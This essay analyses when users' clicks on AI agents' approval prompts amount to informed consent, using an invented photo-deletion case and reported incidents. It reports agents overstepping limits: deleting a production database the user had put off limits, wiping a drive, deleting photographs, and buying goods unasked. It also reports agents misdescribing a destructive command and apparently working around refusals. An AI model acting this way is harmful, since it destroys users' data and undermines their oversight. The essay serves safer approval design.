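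But someone can be at fault for misunderstanding a request without having agreed to it. Suppose a man at Dana's door asks whether he may take her piano, and she nods without listening because she is on the phone. She was careless, but he may not take the piano if he could see that she wasn't listening. If he had no way of telling, he has done nothing wrong in taking it, though she can still ask for it back when she hangs up, as in the case of the misheard lawn blower.

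Companies that run agents are often in the same position as the man who can see the phone. Anthropic has published evidence that people miss most of the dangerous commands they are shown, and miss more as a session goes on. A company with such evidence can't claim that it naturally took each click for a considered decision. One might object that this puts firms that study their users at a disadvantage to firms that don't. The answer is the same as for a company that deliberately kept its agent from checking websites.

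A company's reliance on a user's approval carries some weight when the user understood the main act but skipped the details. If Dana read "Delete 1,200 duplicate photos" and ignored a prominent warning on one of the few prompts she saw that day, the company was entitled to rely on her approval. Her carelessness explains why she can't blame anyone else, but her consent was probably valid because she knew she was agreeing to a deletion and had a fair opportunity to learn the rest.

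A user can share responsibility for a loss she never agreed to, and blame is relevant to deciding who pays. Even if the company lacked permission, a court or an arbitrator might reasonably make a careless user pay part of the cost of recovering her files, just as Dana might owe the man something for carrying the piano back upstairs.

Careless approvals are also a poor guide to what a user wants next. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Anthropic's automated reviewer makes a related mistake. In tests on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, the reviewer let 17 percent through. In most of those cases it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the action. Anthropic's example is the request "Clean up the PR"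 (a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't mention force-overwriting the project's history.

### Whether refusing was a real option

Approval means little if the person couldn't have said no. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person "in the loop" can provide oversight only if she has the power to intervene, enough access to the facts to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for what happens next. A reject button supplies at most the power to intervene. It doesn't help a junior employee who has been told to let the agent finish, or someone who doesn't know what will happen if she presses it.

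Rejecting a request often ends the task, but this needn't make the approval involuntary. If Dana turns down the deletion and the agent stops, she keeps paying $8 a month. She loses a benefit she hoped for, but she hasn't been threatened. A patient who refuses an operation also goes without its benefits, and that doesn't mean the surgeon coerced them.

Refusing a request halfway through a task can leave the user worse off than if the task had never begun. Suppose Dana has asked the agent to move her whole photo archive to a cheaper service. After six hours, it asks to delete the originals it has already copied, to make room for the next batch. If she refuses, her pictures will be split between two services and half the links on her website will be broken.

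Kiener and Patterson's account of duress suggests asking whether the company broke the rules for obtaining consent in bringing her to this point. It broke them if it knew from the start that the deletion would be necessary and kept quiet until she couldn't easily turn back. In that case, she has good reason to say her yes wasn't free. If the storage filled up for reasons no one could have foreseen, she is more like Aristotle's sailors in the storm. She faces a hard choice that the company didn't engineer, and her approval can still be valid if she understands what she is giving up.

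Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than permission prompts, perhaps partly because plans are easier to refuse. Rejecting a plan before work begins can send the agent back to improve it, while rejecting a command in the middle of a job may leave the job stuck. Similarly, nobody in Yan's experiment had to give up the trip to refuse the lounge pass. A high approval rate can therefore come from people who read every request, dislike some of them, and see no convenient way to decline. Neither Anthropic's figures nor the practitioners' survey shows how many people approve requests for this reason.

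The agent also has to respect a refusal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent while fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Agents commonly try another approach when one is blocked, which is helpful if the user objected only to the particular command. When Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks an action, the software instructs Claude to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user.

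Suppose Dana rejects the deletion because she wants to keep her pictures as they are. The agent still needs to free 40 GB, so it shrinks every photograph in the folder to a tenth of its size, using a tool that the developer hasn't marked as needing approval. It hasn't deleted any photographs, but Dana has still lost her originals. The practitioner study recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. With that choice, Dana could have told the agent to leave the photographs alone and free up space elsewhere.

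## Apply the steps to recorded incidents

Dana's case is invented, so we know what her prompt said. Records of real incidents have gaps, and often the agent's request is missing. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 publicly documented failures of deployed agents, which they define broadly to include chatbots and voice assistants. In 261 of them, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. But the reports recorded approval requirements too inconsistently for the researchers to compare incidents on that point.

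Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented in enough detail to apply the steps to, though in one it is unclear whether the user approved anything. In a fourth incident, the agent acted without asking.

### Grigorev's course database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

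The agent was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, called a state file, and its `destroy` command removes everything in that record. Grigorev had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform began building everything again. He stopped the agent when he saw it creating about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected.

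He then asked the agent to delete the duplicates. According to the interview, he told it not to touch production (the live system his students used), to delete only the new resources, and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one, which described the live platform.

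Grigorev gives two versions of what came next. In his article, the agent wrote, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy," and added that this would be "cleaner and simpler", and he didn't stop it. In the interview, he quotes the agent as writing, "how about I just run terraform destroy?" and says he thought it made sense. He also told Rootly that he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, so Claude Code probably displayed no formal approval prompt. His timeline mentions a Terraform "auto-approve" command, so Terraform didn't wait for him to type "yes" either. Neither account makes clear whether he had a list of the resources to be destroyed on his screen.

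The command destroyed the database, the network and the servers behind the platform, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The nightly backups were lost too, because AWS deletes them with the database. Grigorev hadn't known this. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his bill. AWS found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

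Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. On Grigorev's account, that mistake only created the duplicates. The live database came into danger when the correct state file arrived and the agent put it in the working folder. Grigorev therefore most needed to know about a recent danger that the agent itself had created.

In the article's version, Grigorev gave at most tacit consent, since he only let the agent carry on. His silence was still some evidence of consent, because he had stopped the agent earlier that evening and knew he could do so again. In the interview's version, he agreed to a proposal. In both versions, he consented only to removing the duplicates, because the agent presented the command as an easier way to finish that task and Grigorev had already put the live system off limits.

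Grigorev didn't know which state file was in the folder, even if, as someone who teaches Terraform, he knew exactly what `terraform destroy` means. He was in the same position as Dana, who approved a list of files thinking they were spare copies.

The engineer knew that he was letting the agent run the command but had no idea that it could delete the platform, so his ignorance was background with respect to running the command and foreground with respect to deleting the platform. Given his instruction, the missing fact plainly mattered. The loss of the backups mattered separately, since even an engineer who meant to delete the database might have stopped on learning that its backups would be deleted too.

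The agent had unpacked the archive, so that step and Grigorev's instruction were presumably both in the text the model was working from. No person seems to have decided to withhold information from him, so no one is at fault under Bromwich and Millum's control test. But Anthropic supplies Claude Code, which could have listed the resources before running a command to destroy them. Grigorev had turned off the permission checks, which weakens any complaint that nobody asked him. It doesn't excuse describing the command as a cleaner way to remove duplicates when it was about to remove much more.

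The agent had given him one good warning when it advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate. He had refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. But this was general advice, given before the state file changed, and it did not cover what this command would delete.

He could have understood a specific warning immediately. He told Rootly that he would never have unpacked that file and then run `destroy` by hand, "because I know exactly what that does". He could also have refused, which would only have made the cleanup slower.

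Grigorev approved the command without being informed and did not consent to losing the platform. He says the incident was his fault, and he may be right that he relied on the agent too much, but that carelessness doesn't mean he agreed to the loss. The students whose coursework was on the platform hadn't agreed to its destruction either.

The verdict would be less certain if a log showed that he was shown a list that included the database before he let the agent proceed. He would then have had a fair chance to learn what the command would do, and Anthropic could say that he ignored a clear warning. Anthropic would still have to explain why its agent proposed something he had forbidden.

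### Davidov's family photographs

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with the files on a person's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, he approved the agent's request to delete temporary Office files. The agent then deleted a folder containing 15 years of his wife's photographs. The evidence is mainly Davidov's posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the deletion as alleged. His posts paraphrase the request, so it isn't known whether it listed the files or showed a command.

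The reports also differ on which action did the damage. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* says the agent deleted the photographs instead of the temporary files, which suggests that the approved deletion removed the wrong files. But it also quotes Davidov as saying the agent "tried renaming and accidentally deleted" the folder. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot that supports Davidov's version. In it, the agent wrote that its script had run the deletion command `rm -rf` on what it had taken to be a separate, empty folder.

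If the screenshot is accurate, Davidov approved a different deletion from the one that destroyed the photographs. He agreed to delete the temporary files. His original request to organise the desktop may also have covered removing empty folders, since that is an ordinary part of tidying, but neither the approval nor the request covered deleting a folder full of photographs.

He had foreground ignorance of the photographs' deletion, because nothing he had approved suggested that they might be deleted. He may also not have known that the agent's deletions bypassed the trash. The bypass mattered a great deal for the photographs, but it would hardly have mattered for temporary Office files, and his consent to losing those would have been valid even if he didn't know about it.

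Nobody appears to have withheld anything. The script relied on the folder being empty, and listing its contents would have shown that it wasn't. This was a failure to look, which Lazenby and Gabriel treat as seriously as non-disclosure when the other party should have looked. In its guidance on Cowork, Anthropic says that tools able to delete files carry more risk and recommends human oversight when the stakes are high. Davidov could easily have understood the words "delete the folder called photos" and refused. Wang and colleagues cite the incident as an example of limited visibility, because the user couldn't see which files the agent was removing.

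Davidov may have seen a second prompt. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, which advises its staff and students, says that Cowork always requires permission before permanently deleting files. If that was true of the version he used, he may have approved the second deletion as well. Or the script may have deleted the files without triggering the check, or the software may have treated his first permission as covering both deletions. The published accounts don't show which of these happened.

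The photographs belonged to Davidov's wife, so she is in Omar's position. It is unclear from the reports whether she had agreed to let an agent tidy her desktop. Davidov wrote that she forgave him before he had found a way to recover the pictures, but that doesn't mean she had given permission, and forgiveness usually implies that someone did something wrong. The trash was empty, the deletion had already synchronised to the online copy, and she had no working backup. Apple's support staff eventually pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he recovered the folder.

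On this evidence, Davidov validly consented to deleting the temporary files but not to losing the photographs. A record of a second prompt could change that conclusion. If the agent had asked to remove "an empty folder" and he had agreed, he would have approved the harmful command because of a false statement, so his approval would have been uninformed. If the prompt had plainly named his wife's photo folder and its contents, he would have much less reason to complain, but his wife would have as much reason as she does now.

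### Gupta's overwritten files

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reports that he asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent replied that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed creating a new one and moving the files there.

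The command to create the folder failed, but the agent went on as if it had worked. If the destination doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last remained. The agent couldn't recover the others. WinBuzzer doesn't report whether Gupta approved the plan as a whole, each command separately, or nothing.

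If he approved the plan, he knew what the agent was going to attempt. The request could not have mentioned the missing folder, because the folder was found to be missing only after he approved. He had foreground ignorance that the agent would destroy his files, and he would surely have refused if he had known. But the proposal described the work accurately. The problem was that the agent did not check that the new folder existed before it moved anything.

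This resembles an operation in which the surgeon's hand slips. The patient didn't consent to the slip, but nobody consents to accidents, and her complaint is about the surgeon's care. Gupta's complaint is also about carelessness. Grigorev's is different because the `destroy` command worked as designed, but on a system he had told the agent to leave alone. Davidov's case is in between, because removing an empty folder would have been harmless, but the script removed a full one.

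If Gupta approved the plan, his consent to it was valid, and the loss was an accident in carrying it out. That conclusion would change if evidence showed that Google already knew of the danger and left it out of the request. A user's bug report about another coding tool, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes a requested renaming that gave hundreds of images the same name and left only one of them. Once a developer has seen such reports, it knows that a mass renaming may destroy files, and it should tell users before they approve one.

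### Tassos's drive

The contrasting incident, reported in The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), also involves a photographer. Tassos M was using Google's coding platform Antigravity to build an app for rating and sorting pictures. Windows Central reports that he asked the agent to delete the project's cache, its temporary data, so that the app's server could restart.

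The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation and bypasses the Recycle Bin. According to How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025), the command should have targeted a folder inside the project. Recovery software did not recover most of the user's media files, but he told other Reddit users that he had most of the lost material on another drive.

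TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that no prompt or confirmation preceded the deletion. It attributes this to Turbo mode, a setting that lets the agent run commands without asking. How-To Geek presents the setting only as a possible cause, but Tassos blames it in the title of his own video.

The user asked the agent whether he had given it permission to delete the drive. It answered, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that." This answer is poor evidence that he did not consent, because a leading question can get a language model to confess to something it did not do. Better evidence is that he asked the agent to clear the cache and it did not check with him about deleting the drive.

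The only approval Google could point to is Tassos's choice of Turbo mode. That choice gave the agent advance permission to run commands, but a reasonable person would take it to cover only the commands his tasks required, which did not include wiping a drive. Tassos accepted part of the responsibility for trusting the tool and assigned the rest to its makers, but accepting responsibility doesn't mean he consented to the wipe.

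He therefore gave no consent to the deletion, rather than uninformed consent. He didn't know what the agent was about to do, and that obviously mattered, but he was never asked to approve it. Google should have made its software stop before deleting a whole drive. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user alleges that Antigravity erased a C: drive in July 2026, so this may not have been a single lapse.

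Tassos might not have given informed consent even if Antigravity had shown him its usual prompt. A report on the same forum, *[Bug] "Always Proceed" Terminal Auto Execution does not auto-execute commands*, describes that prompt as "Run command?" with buttons marked "Reject" and "Run". Tassos knew a little web programming. If he had seen `rmdir /s /q d:\` beside that question, he might have pressed "Run" because he had just asked for a cleared cache. He would then have approved the command without understanding it, and his case would have been much closer to Grigorev's. The verdict on the actual incident would change only if a log showed that he had approved such a prompt.

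Consent can also be absent when the user has already said no. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a business's live database after the business's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes. An agent can act without consent even if it does no serious damage. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen and charged his card about $31. He might have wanted the eggs, but he had not asked Operator to buy them.

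### Verdicts on the four incidents

| | Grigorev | Davidov | Gupta | Tassos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he agreed to | Removing duplicate resources | Deleting temporary Office files and tidying a desktop | Moving files to a new folder, if he approved the plan | Clearing a cache; running needed commands unprompted |
| Kind of ignorance | Background about the command, foreground about deleting the platform | Foreground about deleting the photographs | Foreground about destroying the files | Foreground about wiping the drive |
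| Whether the missing fact mattered | Yes, he had put production off limits | Yes | Yes, but it arose after the plan | Yes |
| Who should have spoken or checked | Anthropic, through its agent | Anthropic, by having the agent check the folder | Google, by having the agent check that the folder existed | Google, by having the agent stop and ask |
| Whether he could have understood and refused | Yes, easily | Yes, if the prompt had named the folder | Yes, if the agent had stopped when the first step failed | He had no request to refuse |
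| Verdict | Uninformed approval of the command; no consent to losing the platform | Valid consent to deleting the temporary files; none to losing the photographs | Valid consent to the plan, if he approved it; the loss was a careless accident | Consent absent |
| Fact that would change it | He had a list naming the database in front of him | He approved a second prompt | Google knew of the risk and left it out | He saw the command and approved it |

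## Write a request that can obtain informed consent

Grigorev would probably have stopped his agent if its message had ended, "This will delete the course database." An equally specific warning might have saved Davidov's photographs. But a company has to choose that warning from the many true statements it could show, and the user has to understand it. Researchers have started to compare how well people decide with different approval screens.

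### Four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* is about requests that look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In its main example, a user wants an agent to go through supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Something the agent reads leads it to copy individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file is called report.csv. If the user approves, she knows that she is sending a report, but not that it contains the rows she wanted to keep back.

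The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person approved or denied 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The invented tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Half the requests were harmful, meaning they broke a restriction the user had set at the start.

| Screen | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
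|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | The tool's exact inputs as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Event log | The user's original restriction and every earlier step as well, in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
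| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, arranged around the result of the action | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. People given the event log approved far fewer harmful requests than those given the conventional prompt, and scored almost 20 points higher on comprehension. Comprehension matters as much as the approvals for informed consent, because a person can avoid a loss by refusing a harmful request on a hunch, but can consent to a request only if they understand it.

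The consequence screen follows four design principles:

- Restate what the user asked for. The screen repeats her original restriction word for word, so she doesn't have to remember it.
- Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a record of what the software will do, not from the agent's paraphrase, and the software checks again if any of them changes after the review.
- Put the consequence together. One statement above the buttons says that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
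- Make every claim checkable. The user can open the events behind the statement, and missing evidence appears as missing.

The statement describes the result without calling it a violation, so the user can judge whether it is what she wanted. That seems right for a request for consent. Labelling the action "forbidden" might produce more refusals, but it would also make part of the decision for her.

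It is uncertain whether the rearrangement helped. After statistical adjustment, people with the consequence screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people with the event log, but the 95 percent credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true difference, runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The result for harmless requests is just as uncertain. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen, so one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps.

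The study has other limits. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, only 20 saw each screen, and the researchers didn't publish their analysis plan beforehand. The harmful requests also all broke a rule the user had already made, whereas Dana had made no rule about her website. The study is therefore better evidence about helping people enforce their own instructions than about alerting them to something they never considered.

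Fewer than half of a real agent's requests are also likely to be harmful. Suppose that 2 in every 100 are, as in the earlier example, and that people approve each kind at the rates in the table. Out of 1,000 requests, someone with the conventional prompt approves 11 harmful ones and refuses about 82 harmless ones. With the consequence screen, she approves about 5 harmful ones and refuses about 139 harmless ones. If every decision took the median time, she would also spend almost five more hours deciding. That may be worthwhile for requests to delete or publish something, but hardly for requests to rename a file. Participants also found the two fuller screens much more demanding, rating them 44 and 43 on a workload scale, compared with 27 for the conventional prompt.

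### False confidence

A display can make checking easier without making people better at it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Participants saw an ordinary record of the agent's steps for some questions and, for others, a new display that also listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a mark beside each requirement.

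Participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 without it. Accuracy barely changed, from 73 to 77 percent, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. Even that result is uncertain with 12 people, but it is a bad sign for approval prompts, because a user who feels sure she has checked a request has no reason to look again.

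The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed. They had prepared the display by hand from the agent's record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that the question of what an agent's summary contains comes before the question of how people read it.

This may also explain why the consequence screen seemed to have the opposite effect. People's confidence matched their accuracy better with this screen than with any other, but every consequence statement they read was correct. Nobody yet knows how they would have responded to a false one, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls for a study of that.

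Dana's prompt should therefore show a tick beside "Not used on your website" only when ordinary software has checked this, and it should say which checks were not done.

The lists of assumptions seem more promising. In an earlier round of the research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. The other three would have known where to look if the agent had listed "Child's price estimated" as an assumption. Participants in a later round praised the lists and sometimes found errors by reading them.

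### What the request should contain

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) organises its subject as a list of questions, several of which apply to approval prompts. One is what the agent can do, including whether it can make permanent changes and whether someone can interrupt it safely. Another is what the agent is about to do. Bansal and colleagues think the agent should ask permission especially for actions that use up resources, can't be reversed or might go against the user's preferences.

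They also ask whether an action had side effects. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent also signs her up for a new credit card because the card gets her a better deal. They suggest that agents summarise such changes afterwards, but say the user sometimes needs to know beforehand so she can step in. Only the earlier notice can inform her consent, because once the card exists, a summary can at most let her approve it after the fact.

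Suppose the prompt had read, "Book the 9:40 to Denver for $210?" Adding "This also opens a credit card" would disclose the card, but a single "approve" button would still make the user take both or neither. Opening a line of credit in her name needs her separate permission. The agent should ask about the card separately and let her book the flight at the ordinary price if she declines. Similarly, several people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to be able to propose an alternative when the agent stopped for approval, instead of just accepting or rejecting its suggestion.

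Taken together with the earlier steps, these questions suggest that a request should contain:

- the act, in a verb that names what will happen, and the things it will happen to;
- what the user gains from it;
- any side effect that she wouldn't expect and that might lead her to refuse;
- whether she can undo the action, and for how long;
- anything important that the agent assumed or that nobody checked;
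- what else she could choose, including what happens if she refuses.

Many requests need only the first of these. Most people asked "Rename 12 files in Drafts?" want to know nothing more. Bansal and colleagues warn about the opposite error, reporting too much. In their example, an agent manages someone's social media and reports every draft and scheduling change. One update says that a post will now coincide with a sensitive industry event. The user misses this disclosure among dozens of other updates, and the post causes a backlash.

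### Which side effects come first

If a prompt has room for only two side effects, whoever writes it needs some way to rank the side effects and choose which to include. Bansal and colleagues mention cost, irreversibility and surprise as reasons to tell the user about something. The example of Omar's files suggests also considering who bears the effect.

The agent should deal with effects on other people before it ranks anything. If it can leave Omar's files alone, it should, and Dana then has nothing to decide. Otherwise, somebody has to ask Omar, since Dana can't consent for him.

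For effects on the user herself, it makes sense to consider size and reversibility together. A large loss she can undo in a minute usually matters less than a moderate one she can't undo. But she can reverse an effect only if she finds out about it in time. Davidov recovered his wife's photographs because Apple kept deleted files for 30 days and the family noticed the loss within that time. If Dana looks at her website twice a year, a 30-day trash folder won't protect her portfolio.

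A request may not need to mention an effect that the user already expects. Dana knows that deleted photos disappear from their folder, so the prompt can leave that out, however important it is. But a company could claim that its users expect whatever its tool does. It would be safer to start from the legal test of what a reasonable person in the user's position would care about, and leave out only what that person would already assume.

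By this ranking, the permanence of the deletion should come first in Dana's prompt, because it makes every other loss harder to repair. Stating this takes one extra word, "permanently". The website comes next. The change to the folder's "last modified" date doesn't belong in the prompt, since it would hardly alter anyone's decision.

People read some parts of a request more closely than others, and many practitioners check only the name of a file, so the most serious effect belongs in the first line. Another sensible place is directly above the buttons, where the consequence screen puts its statement.

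### Alternatives to a longer prompt

Software can sometimes reveal a side effect before the action, prevent it or make it easier to repair, instead of relying on the prompt to disclose it. The prompt can then stay short.

A trial run shows what an action would change without carrying it out. Terraform, the program in Grigorev's incident, has a `plan` command that lists the resources it would create, alter or destroy. That list would have included his database, but it might not have included the nightly backups, which are deleted by AWS rather than Terraform. A trial run generally leaves out effects that occur outside the system it examines.

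A rehearsal can also miss problems that occur only in the real run. Gupta lost his files because the agent's command to create a folder failed. A rehearsal run as if the folder existed would have shown every file arriving safely.

Limits set in advance prevent some effects instead of describing them. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggest blocking some actions entirely and making agents stop at intervals until a person authorises them to continue. Software can enforce such limits fairly well if it is given the user's prohibitions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also tested a monitor that stopped suspicious actions without asking anyone. For one agent, the monitor reduced the runs that ended in harm from 52 to 6 out of 120, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100.

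The monitor did this well only when it checked against the user's own restriction. When the researchers removed that check, it caught 30 of the 80 harder violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 cases. Flagging sensitive actions in general was a poor substitute for knowing what this user cared about, as was a general warning in a prompt.

A user who limits what an agent may do still doesn't learn what it will do within those limits. If Dana forbids deletion, the agent may still shrink her photographs. She can forbid only the side effects she thinks of, and she has less need of a warning about those. Shavit and colleagues add that an agent may get around a limit by persuading another person, for example by email, to take the forbidden action.

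Reversible steps let the agent act before the user knows every effect. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving the user a ledger of the agent's actions, and say that actions she can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those she approves in advance. This suits routine work, but unexpected effects stay undisclosed until she reads the ledger. Restoring a file also doesn't repair everything, since a client who visited Dana's half-empty portfolio in the meantime may have hired someone else. Reversibility reduces what the user can lose, but it doesn't mean she consented.

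Several companies are developing a more formal kind of approval for purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised, which shops and payment companies can verify. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model, to obtain the user's informed consent before it creates the mandate. If the user is present, she sees the final order, and the mandate applies to that exact order, so the agent can't substitute another.

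If she will be away, she approves limits instead. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets her restrict who receives the money, cap each payment, set a budget and decide whether the agent can reuse the mandate. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, she can also list acceptable shops and products. The agent must repeat back what it thinks she wants to buy, and she must confirm it. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet her request can bring her back to decide.

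Specifying the payee and the amount would prevent some large mistakes. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A mandate for $40 at one grocer would rule that out. But specifying the payee and the amount would not prevent the agent in the flight example from opening a credit card, because applying for a card need not involve a payment.

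A mandate can also leave out terms of the purchase. The sample order in AP2's documentation, for a $199 pair of shoes, includes "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns" but omits the delivery date and who pays for return shipping. AP2's specification leaves the contents of the order to other standards and doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, which is where the cheesecake agent went wrong. Like Dana's click, a signature doesn't show that the user understood what they approved. These details may change, because in April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops sign-in standards, announced that it would use AP2 and a similar framework from Mastercard as a starting point for common standards.

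The table applies the alternatives to Dana's original deletion.

| Alternative | Skipping the trash | Gaps on the website | Loss of Omar's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run of the deletion | Disclosed if the tool reports how it deletes | Undisclosed, since the tool lists files and not the pages that use them | Disclosed if the list names each file's owner |
| Advance ban on permanent deletion | Prevented | Undisclosed, but repairable | Undisclosed, but repairable |
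| Moving files to the trash for 30 days | Prevented | Undisclosed until someone notices the gaps | Undisclosed until Omar looks for his files |
| Payment mandate | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the alternatives discloses the gaps on her website before they appear. Disclosing them in advance requires the agent or some other software to look at the website.

### Dana's prompt rewritten

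The best way to handle two of the side effects in Dana's case is to avoid them. Suppose that 60 of the 1,200 photos belong to Omar, and that none of his are among the 90 on her website. If the agent keeps both groups, it can still delete the other 1,050 photos. If the photos are all about the same size, this frees 35 GB instead of 40 and saves $7 a month instead of $8, so protecting her portfolio and Omar's work costs her only $1 a month.

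The new prompt has 49 words, including the buttons:

> Permanently delete 1,050 duplicate photos from Old Shoots? They skip the trash, so you can't get them back. Saves $7 a month.
>
> Kept: 90 photos used on your website.
>
> Not checked: links from emails or other websites.
>
> Delete permanently / Move to trash for 30 days / Show photos / Keep all

"Permanently delete" states the action and makes clear what kind of deletion it is. The next sentence explains the practical result, even though it may seem repetitive, because Dana could easily skim past "permanently." She needs the number of photos to know how much she is agreeing to. The request should also include the saving, because it was her reason for starting the task and she can't weigh the risk without it.

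The word "duplicate" is less misleading than it was in the original prompt because the website's pictures are now safe. If ordinary software had confirmed that another copy of every photo would survive, the prompt should include this, since few facts would reassure Dana more. Without that check, promising it would be careless.

The line about the 90 photos that the agent won't touch is there because Dana can test it. If she knows that her portfolio has 140 pictures from Old Shoots, she can see that the check missed some. She can also object if she is about to replace the whole site and wants those files gone too. However, the line could create the same false confidence as a green tick, so it should appear only if software has compared the files with the website.

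The "Not checked" line limits that confidence by listing specific places where the photos may still be in use. Dana can then check those places, which a general warning would not help her do.

The buttons repeat what the agent will do, so someone who reads only the buttons still sees the word "permanently". "Move to trash for 30 days" gives Dana a safer alternative. If the service charges for files in the trash, choosing it would delay her saving by a month, which would cost her $7. The prompt doesn't mention this because it is a small, one-time cost. The prompt offers permanent deletion as well because the files are Dana's, and she may prefer to save the money at once, provided she knows what she is giving up.

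The prompt doesn't mention Omar, because nothing happens to his files. It also omits the 40 GB in the original, because the saving conveys why the space matters. The plain sentence replaces the setting `skip_trash=true`. The prompt leaves out the method for finding duplicates, which might make the result look more reliable than it is. The names of the 1,050 files are behind "Show photos", so Dana can inspect them but doesn't have to scroll past them to reach the buttons.

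If the software can't separate the website's pictures from the rest, the agent has to remove the "Kept" line from the request. "This removes 90 photos from your website" should then follow the opening question, because that effect is the most likely to make Dana refuse. If the software can't separate Omar's files, the agent should not show her the request until Omar has agreed.
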